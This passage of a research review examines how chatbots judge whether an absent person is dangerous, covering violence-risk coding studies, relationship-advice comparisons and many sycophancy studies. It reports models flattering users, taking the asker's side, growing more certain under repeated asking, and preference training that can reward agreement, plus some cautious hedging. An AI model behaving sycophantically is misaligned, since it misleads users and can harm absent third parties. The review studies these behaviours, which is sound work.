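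Even if several models roughly agree, a single model may not give the same answer every time. Acklin, Topping and colleagues examined this in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* (2025), using ChatGPT-4o and the TRAP-18, a structured tool for judging whether someone might carry out a terrorist attack alone. The tool has eight warning behaviors, such as directly communicating a threat, and ten background characteristics, such as a personal grievance. ChatGPT-4o described the tool inaccurately, so the researchers first gave it a 2,430-word guide. They then gave it a 2,850-word account of a real, anonymized case and asked it to mark each item as present, absent or unknown.

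The model agreed completely with two trained human coders on the eight warning behaviors. It agreed with them less on the background characteristics, where the coders also disagreed with each other. The model took less than two minutes, while each coder took at least two and a half hours.

The researchers then ran the same material five times to test whether the answers were stable. Three of the five runs differed from the human coders on one warning behavior, and one run recorded a history of criminal violence that neither coder had found. The prompt asked for the least random setting, but typing that into a chat probably has no effect, so an ordinary user could expect similar variation. Wrongly recording past violence is a serious error in a violence assessment, and someone who asks only once has no way to notice it.

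The model never answered "unknown" in the 90 codings from those five runs, although that answer was permitted. This is probably because its instructions were to mark an item absent if the evidence for it was unclear. That rule may be sensible for a long case file, but with an account as sparse as the mother's, it would mean counting everything she left out as a sign of safety.

Acklin and colleagues didn't ask the model for an overall verdict on the man. Finding facts in a long document is easier than predicting what someone will do, and one case can't show how well the model would handle others. One of the four researchers owns the TRAP-18 and earns income from it.

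### Recognizing violence that has already happened

Chatbots seem to recognize violence well when someone describes it to them. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-part study of suicide and self-harm, partner violence, and substance misuse. In 2024 the researchers surveyed 180 adults who had experienced one of these, including 50 who had experienced partner violence, and turned each person's answers into a short case description. 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet had to identify the type of risk and rate its severity as none, low, medium or high.

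Both models identified the type correctly in all 180 cases. GPT-4's severity rating matched the person's own rating 84% of the time, and Claude's matched 81% of the time. The ratings matched most often for partner violence (88% for GPT-4 and 86% for Claude) and least often for suicide and self-harm (80% and 78%).

The partner-violence cases resemble a one-sided account, since the researchers had heard only from the victim. But every case was a real example of one of the three problems. A model that answered "partner violence" to any story about an unhappy relationship would also have scored 100%, so the study can't show how often the models would accuse a harmless partner. For the severity ratings, participants rated the worst danger they had already been in, not their future risk. The researchers had also used GPT-4 to help polish the case descriptions, which may have made them easier for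 GPT-4 to interpret.

In the second part, 111 of the participants read a model's response to their own case. Of these, 86.5% agreed with the actions it suggested, and about 70% felt understood. For the third part, the researchers built a system from three copies of GPT-4o. One talked to a simulated user, another monitored the conversation for signs of risk, and the third carried out a structured assessment if there were any. The system usually completed a full assessment. It had to ask questions before reaching a judgment, which is much closer to what professionals do than replying once to a single message.

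In *Exploring the efficacy of ChatGPT in understanding and identifying intimate partner violence*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested an older model, ChatGPT-3.5, on 500 posts about partner violence and 80 about family tension without violence. The model identified partner violence correctly in 91.2% of cases. That figure alone is weak evidence about false alarms, since a model that labeled every post violent would have caught all 500 violent cases and been right about 86% of the full set. Still, the posts are closer to what chatbots receive than case reports are, because people looking for help wrote them on online forums.

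Recognizing violence is also a different task from predicting it. If a woman writes that her husband broke her wrist, a model that replies "this is partner violence" only has to classify what she reported. The son's mother hasn't described any violence against a person, so a high score on these tests doesn't show that a model could answer her.

### What chatbots advise when nobody asks for a score

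*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) is the largest comparison of open advice. It uses 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where people describe relationship problems and readers vote on the replies. In January 2026, van Nuenen gave the text of each post, without any instructions, to four low-cost models: Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GPT-4.1-nano, Ministral 8B and DeepSeek V3. The paper calls the last model v3.2, but the identifier it lists belongs to an older release. He compared the models' answers with the top-voted human reply.

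His main measure counts words. "Leave" words include "break up", "divorce" and "run", and "stay" words include "communicate", "compromise" and "couples therapy". The leave ratio of a set of replies is

leave words ÷ (leave words + stay words)

He looked separately at 153 posts where at least 70% of the longer, well-rated comments used leave-oriented language. He describes these posts as cases of clear abuse, discovered infidelity or threats to safety.

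| Leave ratio | All 11,565 posts | The 153 posts where most commenters favored leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top-voted Reddit reply | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the 153 posts, the models' ratios average 0.46, about half the human figure. The ratio doesn't count recommendations, so it doesn't support Van Nuenen's statement that models recommend exit about half as often as people do. For example, a reply that says "I can't tell you whether to leave" gets the highest possible score, while one that tells a woman to pack a bag and go to her sister's tonight isn't counted. Models probably do recommend leaving less often than people, since readers who compared 50 pairs of replies by hand judged the human one more leave-oriented in 76% of them.

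In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticized her friendships and had started timing her trips to the grocery store. The top reply called this controlling behavior and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counseling. If her account is accurate, the chatbot's advice could be dangerous, because controlling behavior is among the Danger Assessment's strongest predictors of a killing.

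However, the top reply on this forum is an extreme benchmark for a chatbot. Voters there reward certainty, and van Nuenen thinks that friends, relatives or strangers offline would usually be less blunt. He also acknowledges that commenters have only one side of the story and never learn how their advice turned out. The way he selected the 153 posts makes the comparison more extreme. He picked posts where commenters had urged the person to leave, then measured how strongly the top commenter did so, so the human figure was bound to be high. He reports that the gap between people and models grows as he raises the 70% threshold, but this selection would produce at least some of that growth.

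Many of the 153 posts may not have involved violence. Controlling behavior was the issue in 28% of them, and another 20% were about infidelity or came from people already considering a breakup. Advice to leave an unfaithful partner can be good even if he has never hurt anyone.

The four models were more cautious than Reddit throughout, but they did respond to the more alarming posts. Each model's ratio rose by between 0.14 and 0.20 on the 153 posts, and the models' average was about half the human figure in both columns of the table. These figures suggest something milder than Van Nuenen's conclusion that the models' caution works as a ceiling, which stays in place however clear the situation is.

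The models' caution also seems to be partly a default style. When van Nuenen told them to answer like a commenter on the forum, the gap in hedging shrank by 48% and the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%. Even without that instruction, DeepSeek ended its answer to one woman with the word "RUN".

The models' answers included suggestions to consider the other person's point of view, which commenters almost never made. These suggestions appeared 32 times as often in Ministral's answers as in the commenters' replies, and ten times as often in GPT-4.1-nano's. Van Nuenen makes the fair point that people in controlling relationships have often already heard that they are overreacting and that their partner means well. But when the asker has described someone unfairly, such a suggestion may be the only thing in the conversation that helps the absent person.

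### Whether they ask enough questions

A cautious reply is more useful if the chatbot also tries to find out more. Laura Vowels, who led the three-part study, also led a much larger test of this, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026). It evaluated 33 models in 125 configurations, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which are far newer than the models in the other studies. Each model talked with 200 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. The patients' problems included suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, often in combination, though some patients had none of these. GPT-4o scored the conversations using a list of criteria, and its scores matched clinicians' agreed ratings on 94% of items in a validation set.

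Domestic violence had the lowest average score of the four risks, at 88.9 out of 100. Configurations ranged from 51.1 to 96.9, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. Across all four risks, the models averaged 99.8 for "clinical judgement" but only 79.9 for "risk exploration", where the worst configuration scored 22.1. Risk exploration means finding out how serious and immediate the danger is, what is making it worse and what might protect the person. Weaker models could be supportive without asking about these things. Giving models more time to reason didn't improve their handling of risk on average.

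The domestic-violence results are also the least certain. GPT-4o and the clinicians agreed on 82% of the risk-exploration items for domestic violence, compared with 88% or 89% for the other risks. And some conversations reached the 20-turn limit before the model had covered everything, particularly when the patient had several problems.

Risk exploration would be the most useful response to the mother's message. A chatbot that asked whether her son has ever hurt anyone, whether there is a gun in the house and whether he has talked about killing himself would learn more from her answers than from rereading her six sentences. K-Bench suggests that the best current models might ask such questions and that many others would miss some of them. But its simulated patients talk about risks to themselves, including from a violent partner. The benchmark doesn't score what a model concludes about the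 partner, so a model could score well on domestic violence and still call too many partners dangerous.

### Firm verdicts in long conversations

Chatbots don't always hedge when people talk to them freely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated methods to analyze 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found a group of conversations in which Claude confidently called users' partners "abusive", "narcissistic" or "manipulative" and told the users to leave or block them. Some users decided to end a relationship based directly on what Claude had said.

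These conversations are uncommon. The researchers looked for exchanges that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, and severe forms of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Milder forms were more common when people discussed their personal lives, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of these distortions. That figure covers much more than labels for partners. Nobody could check whether the partners were abusive, so some of the labels may have been right. The labels also describe character or past behavior and are not predictions of what the partner will do next.

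The length of a conversation may help explain why Claude sounds so different here from the models in van Nuenen's study. He collected one reply to each post, while the conversations with firm verdicts on partners ran from 15 to more than 200 exchanges, and users kept asking questions such as "is this manipulation". (Experiments on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, bear on why repeated asking might matter.)

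Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, tested how models respond to repeated asking, using eight that anyone can download, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. They gave each model 604 stories about someone's ambiguous behavior in an everyday situation and asked what might explain it. When the narrator hadn't mentioned a mental health problem, only 4.8% of the models' first explanations expressed high certainty. The researchers then asked three more times without adding any facts about what had happened, and the models became more certain.

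The wording of the requests explains part of this increase in certainty. The researchers first asked for several plausible explanations, which invites a tentative answer, and last asked for a clearer one. But the models were also more certain when that last request came at the end of the conversation than when it came at the start. None of the stories was about violence. If the finding carries over, a mother who asks "but is he dangerous?" for the fourth time could get a firmer answer than she got the first time, based on the same six sentences.

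### Do chatbots score high and advise cautiously?

The evidence that models give high scores comes mainly from Farber's ten cases. Riedman found no clear difference between models and police officers. In an earlier study that Vowels, Vohra and colleagues cite, ChatGPT tended to rate the severity of suicide risk lower than health professionals did. Results also conflict in cybersecurity, where the threats are to computers. *Benchmarking LLMs for Threat Level Determination* (2026) reports that models without special training overrate threats, but in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, gave lower risk ratings than human experts. There is no good reason to think that chatbots overrate every kind of danger when asked for a number.

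The evidence that chatbots give cautious advice is stronger, since it comes from thousands of real posts and models from four companies. But it covers only first replies from low-cost models, and the long Claude conversations show that a chatbot can also be very firm.

The findings may depend as much on which people the chatbots were compared with as on the chatbots themselves. Farber compared them with criminologists, who were used to offenders and looked for signs of improvement. Van Nuenen compared them with strangers who had won votes for being direct. The same chatbot opinion of a violent husband could seem alarmist compared with the criminologists' views and timid compared with the strangers'.

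The two studies also measured different things. A risk score rates how dangerous someone is, while the leave ratio concerns what the asker should do. A chatbot could rate a man as very dangerous and still be careful about telling his wife to leave immediately, with good reason, because a recent separation is another of the Danger Assessment's strongest predictors of a killing. So hedged advice about leaving doesn't show that a model would rate the danger as low.

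The form of the question probably still matters, for a simpler reason. If the mother asks how dangerous her son is on a scale of 1 to 10, a chatbot that complies has to give a number, even if "I can't tell" would be the better answer. It might well pick 5 or 6 because it is unsure. She could easily read that as a fifty-fifty chance that he will hurt someone, when the real chance for boys like him is probably far lower. In an open reply, the chatbot could express the same uncertainty by asking a question or listing possibilities.

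A reasonable guess is that a recent chatbot would first answer her tentatively, with some explanations for his behavior and some advice, and would be more likely to label his risk if she asked for a score or kept pressing. This is uncertain because most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, and K-Bench, which covers the newest ones, doesn't include requests for a verdict on an absent person. Researchers also usually reach models through a programming interface, whereas the apps that families use may add memory, safety filters or hidden instructions that change the answer.

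An experiment could settle most of this by giving the same accounts to the same models and changing only whether the request is for a score, a yes or no, or advice on what to do. The accounts would have to describe harmless people as well as dangerous ones, and the researchers would need to know what each person went on to do. The studies that followed abused women could be a starting point, because they include both the women's accounts and their later reports of assault.

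## Taking the side of the person who asks

People who ask a chatbot about a relative often hope for a particular answer. The mother may want to hear that she is right to be frightened, or that her son would never hurt anyone. If the chatbot just gives her the answer she wants, she learns nothing about him. Agreement or flattery at the cost of accuracy is called sycophancy. There is good evidence that chatbots are sycophantic when people ask who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Nobody seems to have tested whether they are also sycophantic when people ask who is dangerous, where it could cause false reassurance as well as false alarms.

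### Agreement, empathy and sycophancy

A chatbot can agree with someone without being sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user expresses a belief, preference or assumption, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift compromises sound reasoning. Politeness, warmth, empathy and genuine agreement don't meet the third condition on their own.

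Suppose the mother writes that she is scared of her son. "That sounds frightening" is empathy, because it acknowledges her fear without judging him. "Yes, lock the gun away tonight" is agreement, and it is correct. "Yes, he is dangerous" goes beyond what her six sentences can support, and would be sycophantic if the chatbot said it because she was scared. It would still be sycophantic if he later attacked someone, because the chatbot had no good grounds for saying it.

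A single reply doesn't show why the model agreed with the user. The model might have given a neutral stranger the same answer, and then the fault would be overconfidence. So researchers compare large numbers of replies with people's answers, or they give a model the same dispute and change only whose side the user is on.

*FIGS* (2026), a test designed not to penalize empathy, includes a family dispute in which the user has locked out a man called Ren and warned business contacts about him. The evidence against Ren is some missing items and three inquiries in his notebook. When the user asked Grok 4.6 to say that these actions were proportionate, it answered, "It was proportionate." The response failed the test because the model approved the user's choice before assessing the evidence. Later in the conversation, Grok helped the user plan apologies, including one to Ren.

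Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that the word "sycophancy" implies an attempt to win approval, yet none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic replies. They recommend a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", for studies without human participants. That seems fair, though the harm to a person absent from the conversation would be the same under either name.

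### The four ELEPHANT measures

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the best-known test for personal advice. It builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A reply can protect the user's face by praising or supporting them, or by avoiding anything that might challenge them. For the first three of the test's four measures, the table compares 11 models with people who answered the same 3,027 requests for advice.

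| Measure | What counts as sycophantic | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Telling users that their feelings or views are justified | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or making vague suggestions in place of clear guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's description of the situation without question | 88% | 60% |
| Moral | Clearing whichever party is speaking | 48% of conflicts | not measured |

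The framing measure is the most relevant to the mother's question. If she asks how to protect herself from her violent son, a model that answers only with safety advice has accepted that he is violent. Cheng and colleagues collected 3,777 statements containing a doubtful assumption, and the models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time. When one user wrote about a "psycho girlfriend", the model Qwen replied that the user might be seeing concerning behaviors from her. GPT-5 suggested looking at specific behaviors instead of labels and asked what had been happening. But GPT-5 had the highest score of any model on this part of the test, so its good answer here wasn't typical.

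The indirectness measure is a poor fit for the mother's question because it counts hedging as a fault. That makes sense when someone has plainly behaved badly and needs to be told so. But the most accurate answer to the mother is "I can't tell from this whether he will hurt anyone," and the measure could count that as sycophantic. Validation is also sometimes appropriate, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. A chatbot should tell a woman whose husband has broken her wrist that her fear is justified.

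### One conflict, two tellers

The fourth measure comes closest to the problem of one-sided accounts. It uses posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which readers had sided with the writer, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other party's point of view. They then showed a model each version separately and told it to answer only whether the writer was at fault. If the model clears both writers, its answers contradict the forum's verdict and seemingly each other.

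In the original version of one dispute, a young woman asks if she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the rewritten version, the mother asks if she was wrong to say that. Gemini's answers cleared the daughter and blamed the mother, while GPT-4o's answers cleared both.

On average, the models cleared both tellers in 48% of pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22% and GPT-4o in 40%, while the seven models with downloadable weights ranged from 49% to 68%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a student project that audited the test, Wang (2026) reports a lower rate for DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers.

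A model may clear both tellers for reasons other than favoritism. The two versions stress different facts, so a careful reader could reach different conclusions from them. A model that judged that neither party had done anything very wrong would also have to clear both, because the instructions allowed only two answers. The forum's readers voted only on the original posts, so their votes don't test Cheng and colleagues' assumption that people would side with only one party. People who read only the rewritten version might well have cleared its teller too, given how strongly one side's arguments swayed the students in Brenner and colleagues' experiment.

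A more tightly controlled experiment suggests that favoritism does play a part. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) kept the content of each dispute the same and changed only which position belonged to the user. The two models they tested, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, still mostly leaned toward the user. Telling them to disregard which side the user was on did not solve the problem. Both models are now old, but the design rules out different facts as the explanation.

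In the mother's case, too, a chatbot could side with whoever asks. In her son's version, she had been reading his messages, he hit the door so he wouldn't shout in her face, and "you'll be sorry" meant he would move out at 18. A chatbot might tell her that his behavior is threatening and tell him that hers is controlling. Both statements could be true, but neither would show whether he is going to hurt anyone.

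### What agreement does to the asker

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study in the journal *Science*, asked what happens to people who receive such replies. They first measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, endorsed something the user had done or planned to do:

endorsement rate = endorsing replies ÷ (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

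Across the study, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. People had endorsed 39% of actions in ordinary requests for advice, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The models endorsed the writer in 51% of 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as deceiving or hurting someone.

These rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly disapproved. The typical model's rate for ordinary advice is based on only 885 of the 3,027 questions. The human rate for the forum posts is zero because the researchers picked posts that readers had condemned. They got similar results when they used other people's judgments as the comparison, so the finding is less likely to merely reflect a harsh forum. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to a letter about the study,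 accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, since people use chatbots as advisers, assistants and neutral outside opinions, and expect different amounts of agreement from each.

The study then describes three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which the forum had judged the writer wrong. They then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their past and discussed it over eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. The approving model endorsed people about as often as leading commercial systems do.

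People who discussed their own conflict with the approving model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, an increase of 25%. They were also about half a point, or 10%, less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where that rating rose by 62% and 43% and willingness to make amends fell by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

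Making the reply's tone warmer or colder did not significantly change these effects, nor did telling people that the reply came from an AI. Participants trusted the AI's advice less than the same advice from a supposed human, but it influenced them just as much. They also rated approving replies 9% to 15% better and were more willing to use the approving model again. Many described the model as "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their views.

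The direction of these effects is convincing, but what they mean for a frightened user is less clear. The experiments had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So they can't show how much of the gap came from approval making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. They also recorded what people intended to do, not what they did. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so greater willingness to apologize wasn't always an improvement, and it would be a bad result for a woman whose partner was threatening her.

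For the mother, the more likely harm is that she becomes so sure of her own reading of the argument that she never asks her son what he meant. His answer would be better evidence than anything the chatbot could add. The approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, but none of the experiments measured whether a chatbot's agreement makes people think someone else is violent.

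### The app and the wording

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tests whether apps are more sycophantic than the programming interfaces that researchers usually study. Klem and Peters ran the ELEPHANT measures on four newer models through both apps and programming interfaces. They used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault and 1,000 pairs of opposing accounts. The table pools all four measures.

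| Share of answers scored as sycophantic | App | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the app than through the programming interface. ChatGPT also cleared both tellers more often in the app, by 24 percentage points. DeepSeek did so much less often in the app, in 43% of pairs compared with 82% through the programming interface. Klem and Peters suggest this might reflect the value Chinese culture places on harmony. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the same Chinese company makes both versions. Hidden instructions in the app seem at least as plausible, though the study couldn't identify which feature of any app made the difference.

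Pooled figures like these also depend on what the test counts. Much of Claude's increase came from indirectness, which was 31 points higher in the app, and some of that may have been politeness. Klem and Peters note that Gemini was the most sycophantic model on another benchmark, which mainly measures agreement with factual claims, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Ranking chatbots by sycophancy is therefore of little use without specifying what kind of sycophancy is meant.

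Small changes in wording also affect how often models agree with the user. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job. He asked about both options in each decision, so a model's own preference canceled out. In the main version, the models agreed 48% of the time with a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), 41% when the user ended with "right?" and 68% when the user ended with "maybe?". Of the 106 models, 103 agreed more often with "maybe?" than with "right?".

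Newer models tended to resist questions ending in "right?" more than older ones did. Claude Fable 5, for example, agreed 32 points less often than when asked the neutral question. But this resistance seems tied to the phrase. When users said they had already settled on an option and then asked whether it was the better one, agreement rose by an average of 24 points, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. A newer model might therefore push back against "he's dangerous, right?" but still agree with a mother who says she has concluded that he is dangerous and asks whether she is correct.

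A chatbot might also agree more readily with an unsure mother than with a certain one. Part of the effect of "maybe?" arises because it is easier to accept that something may be true than that it is true. In a version of the question that made this reading less likely, the gap shrank to about 21 points. Parikh measured only agreement, because a "no" could also be a refusal to choose. The questions were about topics such as cat names and job offers, so the results may not apply to violence.

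Asking again may also make a chatbot agree more with the user. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash 2,400 requests for romantic advice and followed each reply with "Are you sure?". In their second replies, the models more often accepted the user's description of the situation and supported the user's position, though Gemini's support increased much less than GPT-5 Mini's. The increase in accepting the user's description is uncertain because the automated scores for it often differed widely from the researchers' own. Still, the direction of the results fits Fong and colleagues' finding that models grow more certain when someone keeps asking.

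### How training on preferences could cause it

Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and then train it to be a useful assistant. Much of this later training uses preferences:

1. A person or another model sees two replies to the same message and picks the better one.
2. Developers collect many such choices, and often train a separate "reward model" to predict them.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that it produces more replies like the winners.
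4. If agreeable replies win a little more often, agreeing becomes a way for the chatbot to score well, whether or not the user is right.

Nobody in this training process speaks for the absent person. Someone comparing two replies to a wife's complaint about her husband has only her account, and can't tell which reply is fairer to him. In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of this kind of training (quoted in Simanaitis Says, 2026).

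The preference data support this explanation only weakly. In their ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of preferred and rejected replies to requests for advice. The preferred replies validated the user slightly more often (38% versus 33%) and were slightly more often indirect (58% versus 54%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing. So preferences of this kind don't explain why models so rarely question a user's description. Models may just be answering the question as the user put it, which people also do most of the time.

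In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta graded replies in three large collections of human choices, counting agreement as sycophantic only if the user's claim didn't deserve it. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one. The gap between the two shares of comparisons was 10.6 percentage points in a collection by Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on people in five countries. In most comparisons in the last two, the replies were equally agreeable.

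Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the simple claim that raters like flattery. But personal disputes look like an exception in Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was 23.4 points for mistaken claims about moral or interpersonal matters, compared with 14.2 points for correct factual claims. For the same kind of mistaken claims, the preference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's collection and slightly negative in Community Alignment. A model trained on ordinary users' votes might well learn to take the asker's side in a family argument, while one trained on a different collection might not.

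Automated judges are another possible cause. Developers increasingly have one model grade another's replies against written criteria, and those criteria can reward agreement by accident. When the researchers asked Claude Opus to write criteria for "supportiveness", some of them rewarded replies for validating the user's views and penalized them for challenging the user's position. For each of 20 such values, the researchers trained one small Llama model on criteria that emphasized the value and another on criteria that emphasized its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. However, the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Among randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and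 others reduced it.

More direct evidence comes from models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Parikh ran his cat-name and job-offer questions on four such series. All of the models showed the "maybe?" effect after the later training, and none did before. In the largest of the OLMo models, the extra agreement that came from stating a settled preference rose from 19 to 42 points at the stage that trains directly on preferences. This is good evidence that later training increases agreement. It doesn't show that human raters wanted more agreement, because these stages can also use choices and scores that don't come from people.

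### What the chatbot remembers about the asker

Apps can add facts about the user to a conversation, from a stored profile or from earlier chats. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote messages from invented users, designed to draw out unwarranted agreement, and sometimes put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile had little effect, so the increase came from the match between profile and user.

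The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. Even without a profile, long chats about someone's life raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, including when the chats belonged to a different invented user. A long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it slightly. The users and profiles were invented, so these figures show how sensitive the models are but aren't estimates of what happens in real apps.

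Memory could still help the mother. If she told the chatbot in March that her son had threatened her with a knife, it should take that into account in June. If the app has stored only that she is anxious, religious and recently divorced, it has little information about her son, but those details could change how readily the model agrees with her. A sensible memory system would treat them differently from a report of a threat.

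Users' apparent openness to disagreement mattered more than the profile did. With no profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34% of the time with users who showed little openness and 14% of the time with those who showed the most. Chatbots may therefore be least likely to challenge people who have already made up their minds about a relative.

### "Dangerous" and "he would never"

Siding with the person who asks could push a violence-risk judgment either way. A resentful ex-partner who writes that everyone is too naive to see what a man is like may be told he is dangerous. The same man's mother, who writes that he is gentle and has just had a bad week, may be told he would never hurt anyone.

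A chatbot may be less easily swayed by a user's praise of someone than by criticism. In *The Moral Cost of Agreement*, Zhou, Littlejohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's stated moral rating of something shifts a model's own rating. The effect was uneven, and strongly positive cues had little effect or even moved the model the other way. If that carries over to judgments of violence risk, parents who insist that their son is a wonderful person might have some trouble getting a chatbot to agree. But rating how moral an action is differs a good deal from predicting what someone will do.

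No study cited here shows that sycophancy makes chatbots more likely to call people dangerous, and some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea well. Farber's case reports had no worried relative asking for a particular answer, so sycophancy can't easily explain why the chatbots scored those offenders higher than the criminologists did. The models in van Nuenen's study often urged people to consider their partner's point of view instead of simply taking the asker's side. The long conversations in which Claude called partners "abusive" or "narcissistic" fit better, because those users kept asking for confirmation. But nobody knows whether Claude would have used the same labels with a neutral asker.

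A calculation shows why the direction would matter. Suppose 1,000 people each ask about someone, half hoping to hear that the person is dangerous and half hoping for reassurance, and their hopes have nothing to do with the real danger. If 1% of the people they ask about become violent, a chatbot that always agreed would give 495 false alarms and 5 false reassurances, so nearly all its mistakes would be accusations. If 20% do, it would give 400 false alarms and 100 false reassurances, so a fifth of its mistakes would leave someone unprotected.

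A chatbot that always agreed with the person asking would be exactly as accurate as that person. People's fears are somewhat related to the danger they face, and women whose partners have already assaulted them judge their risk about as accurately as many formal tools do. The chatbot's answers might therefore look respectable in a test.

But the asker would gain no information from such a chatbot, though she might think she had. Suppose the mother privately puts the chance that her son will hurt someone at 5%, and the chatbot says he is dangerous. If she treats this like the report of the neutral observer described earlier, with a likelihood ratio of 12, her estimate rises to about 39%. If the chatbot would have agreed with her whether or not he was dangerous, the right ratio is 1, and her estimate should stay at 5%.

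## Overconfidence and missing information

Even a chatbot that took neither side could sound more certain than a six-sentence account of a dispute justifies. Researchers have often found that language models, the systems behind chatbots, are overconfident, but the results depend on how they question the models and which kind of confidence they measure. Evidence that models answer too readily when users leave out important information is more consistent, though most of it comes from mathematics, medicine and general knowledge.

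### Three kinds of confidence

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. If the mother asks for a yes or no answer to "Is he going to hurt someone?", the model might assign 55% to "yes" and 45% to "no". The app shows only the word the model picks, not these internal probabilities, so she would read "yes" without knowing that "no" was almost as likely.

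The model can also state a percentage, such as "there's a 20% chance". It generates that figure the same way it generates any other text, so the figure may not match the model's internal probability. Without giving a number, it can still sound firm ("he's dangerous") or tentative ("he may be going through something").

A chatbot's reply can leave a firm impression even when some of it is tentative. Suppose the chatbot replies: "I can't diagnose your son or predict the future. But withdrawal, property damage, a fixation on weapons and an explicit threat are serious warning signs, and together they form a pattern you shouldn't ignore." The first sentence hedges, but partly about a diagnosis the mother didn't ask for. In the second, the chatbot doesn't hedge. It describes some videos as a fixation and "you'll be sorry" as an explicit threat, and it leaves out that most boys who do these things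 probably never hurt anyone. The mother would likely conclude that her son is dangerous, although the chatbot never said so and gave no probability that anyone could later check.

A good reply has to convey both how likely violence is and how little anyone can know about that from her message. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models put likelihood and uncertainty into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and the next best model scored 0.78, but no model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. So a recent chatbot might describe a 5% risk accurately but fail to convey that the 5% is a guess.

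### Language models as risk scorers

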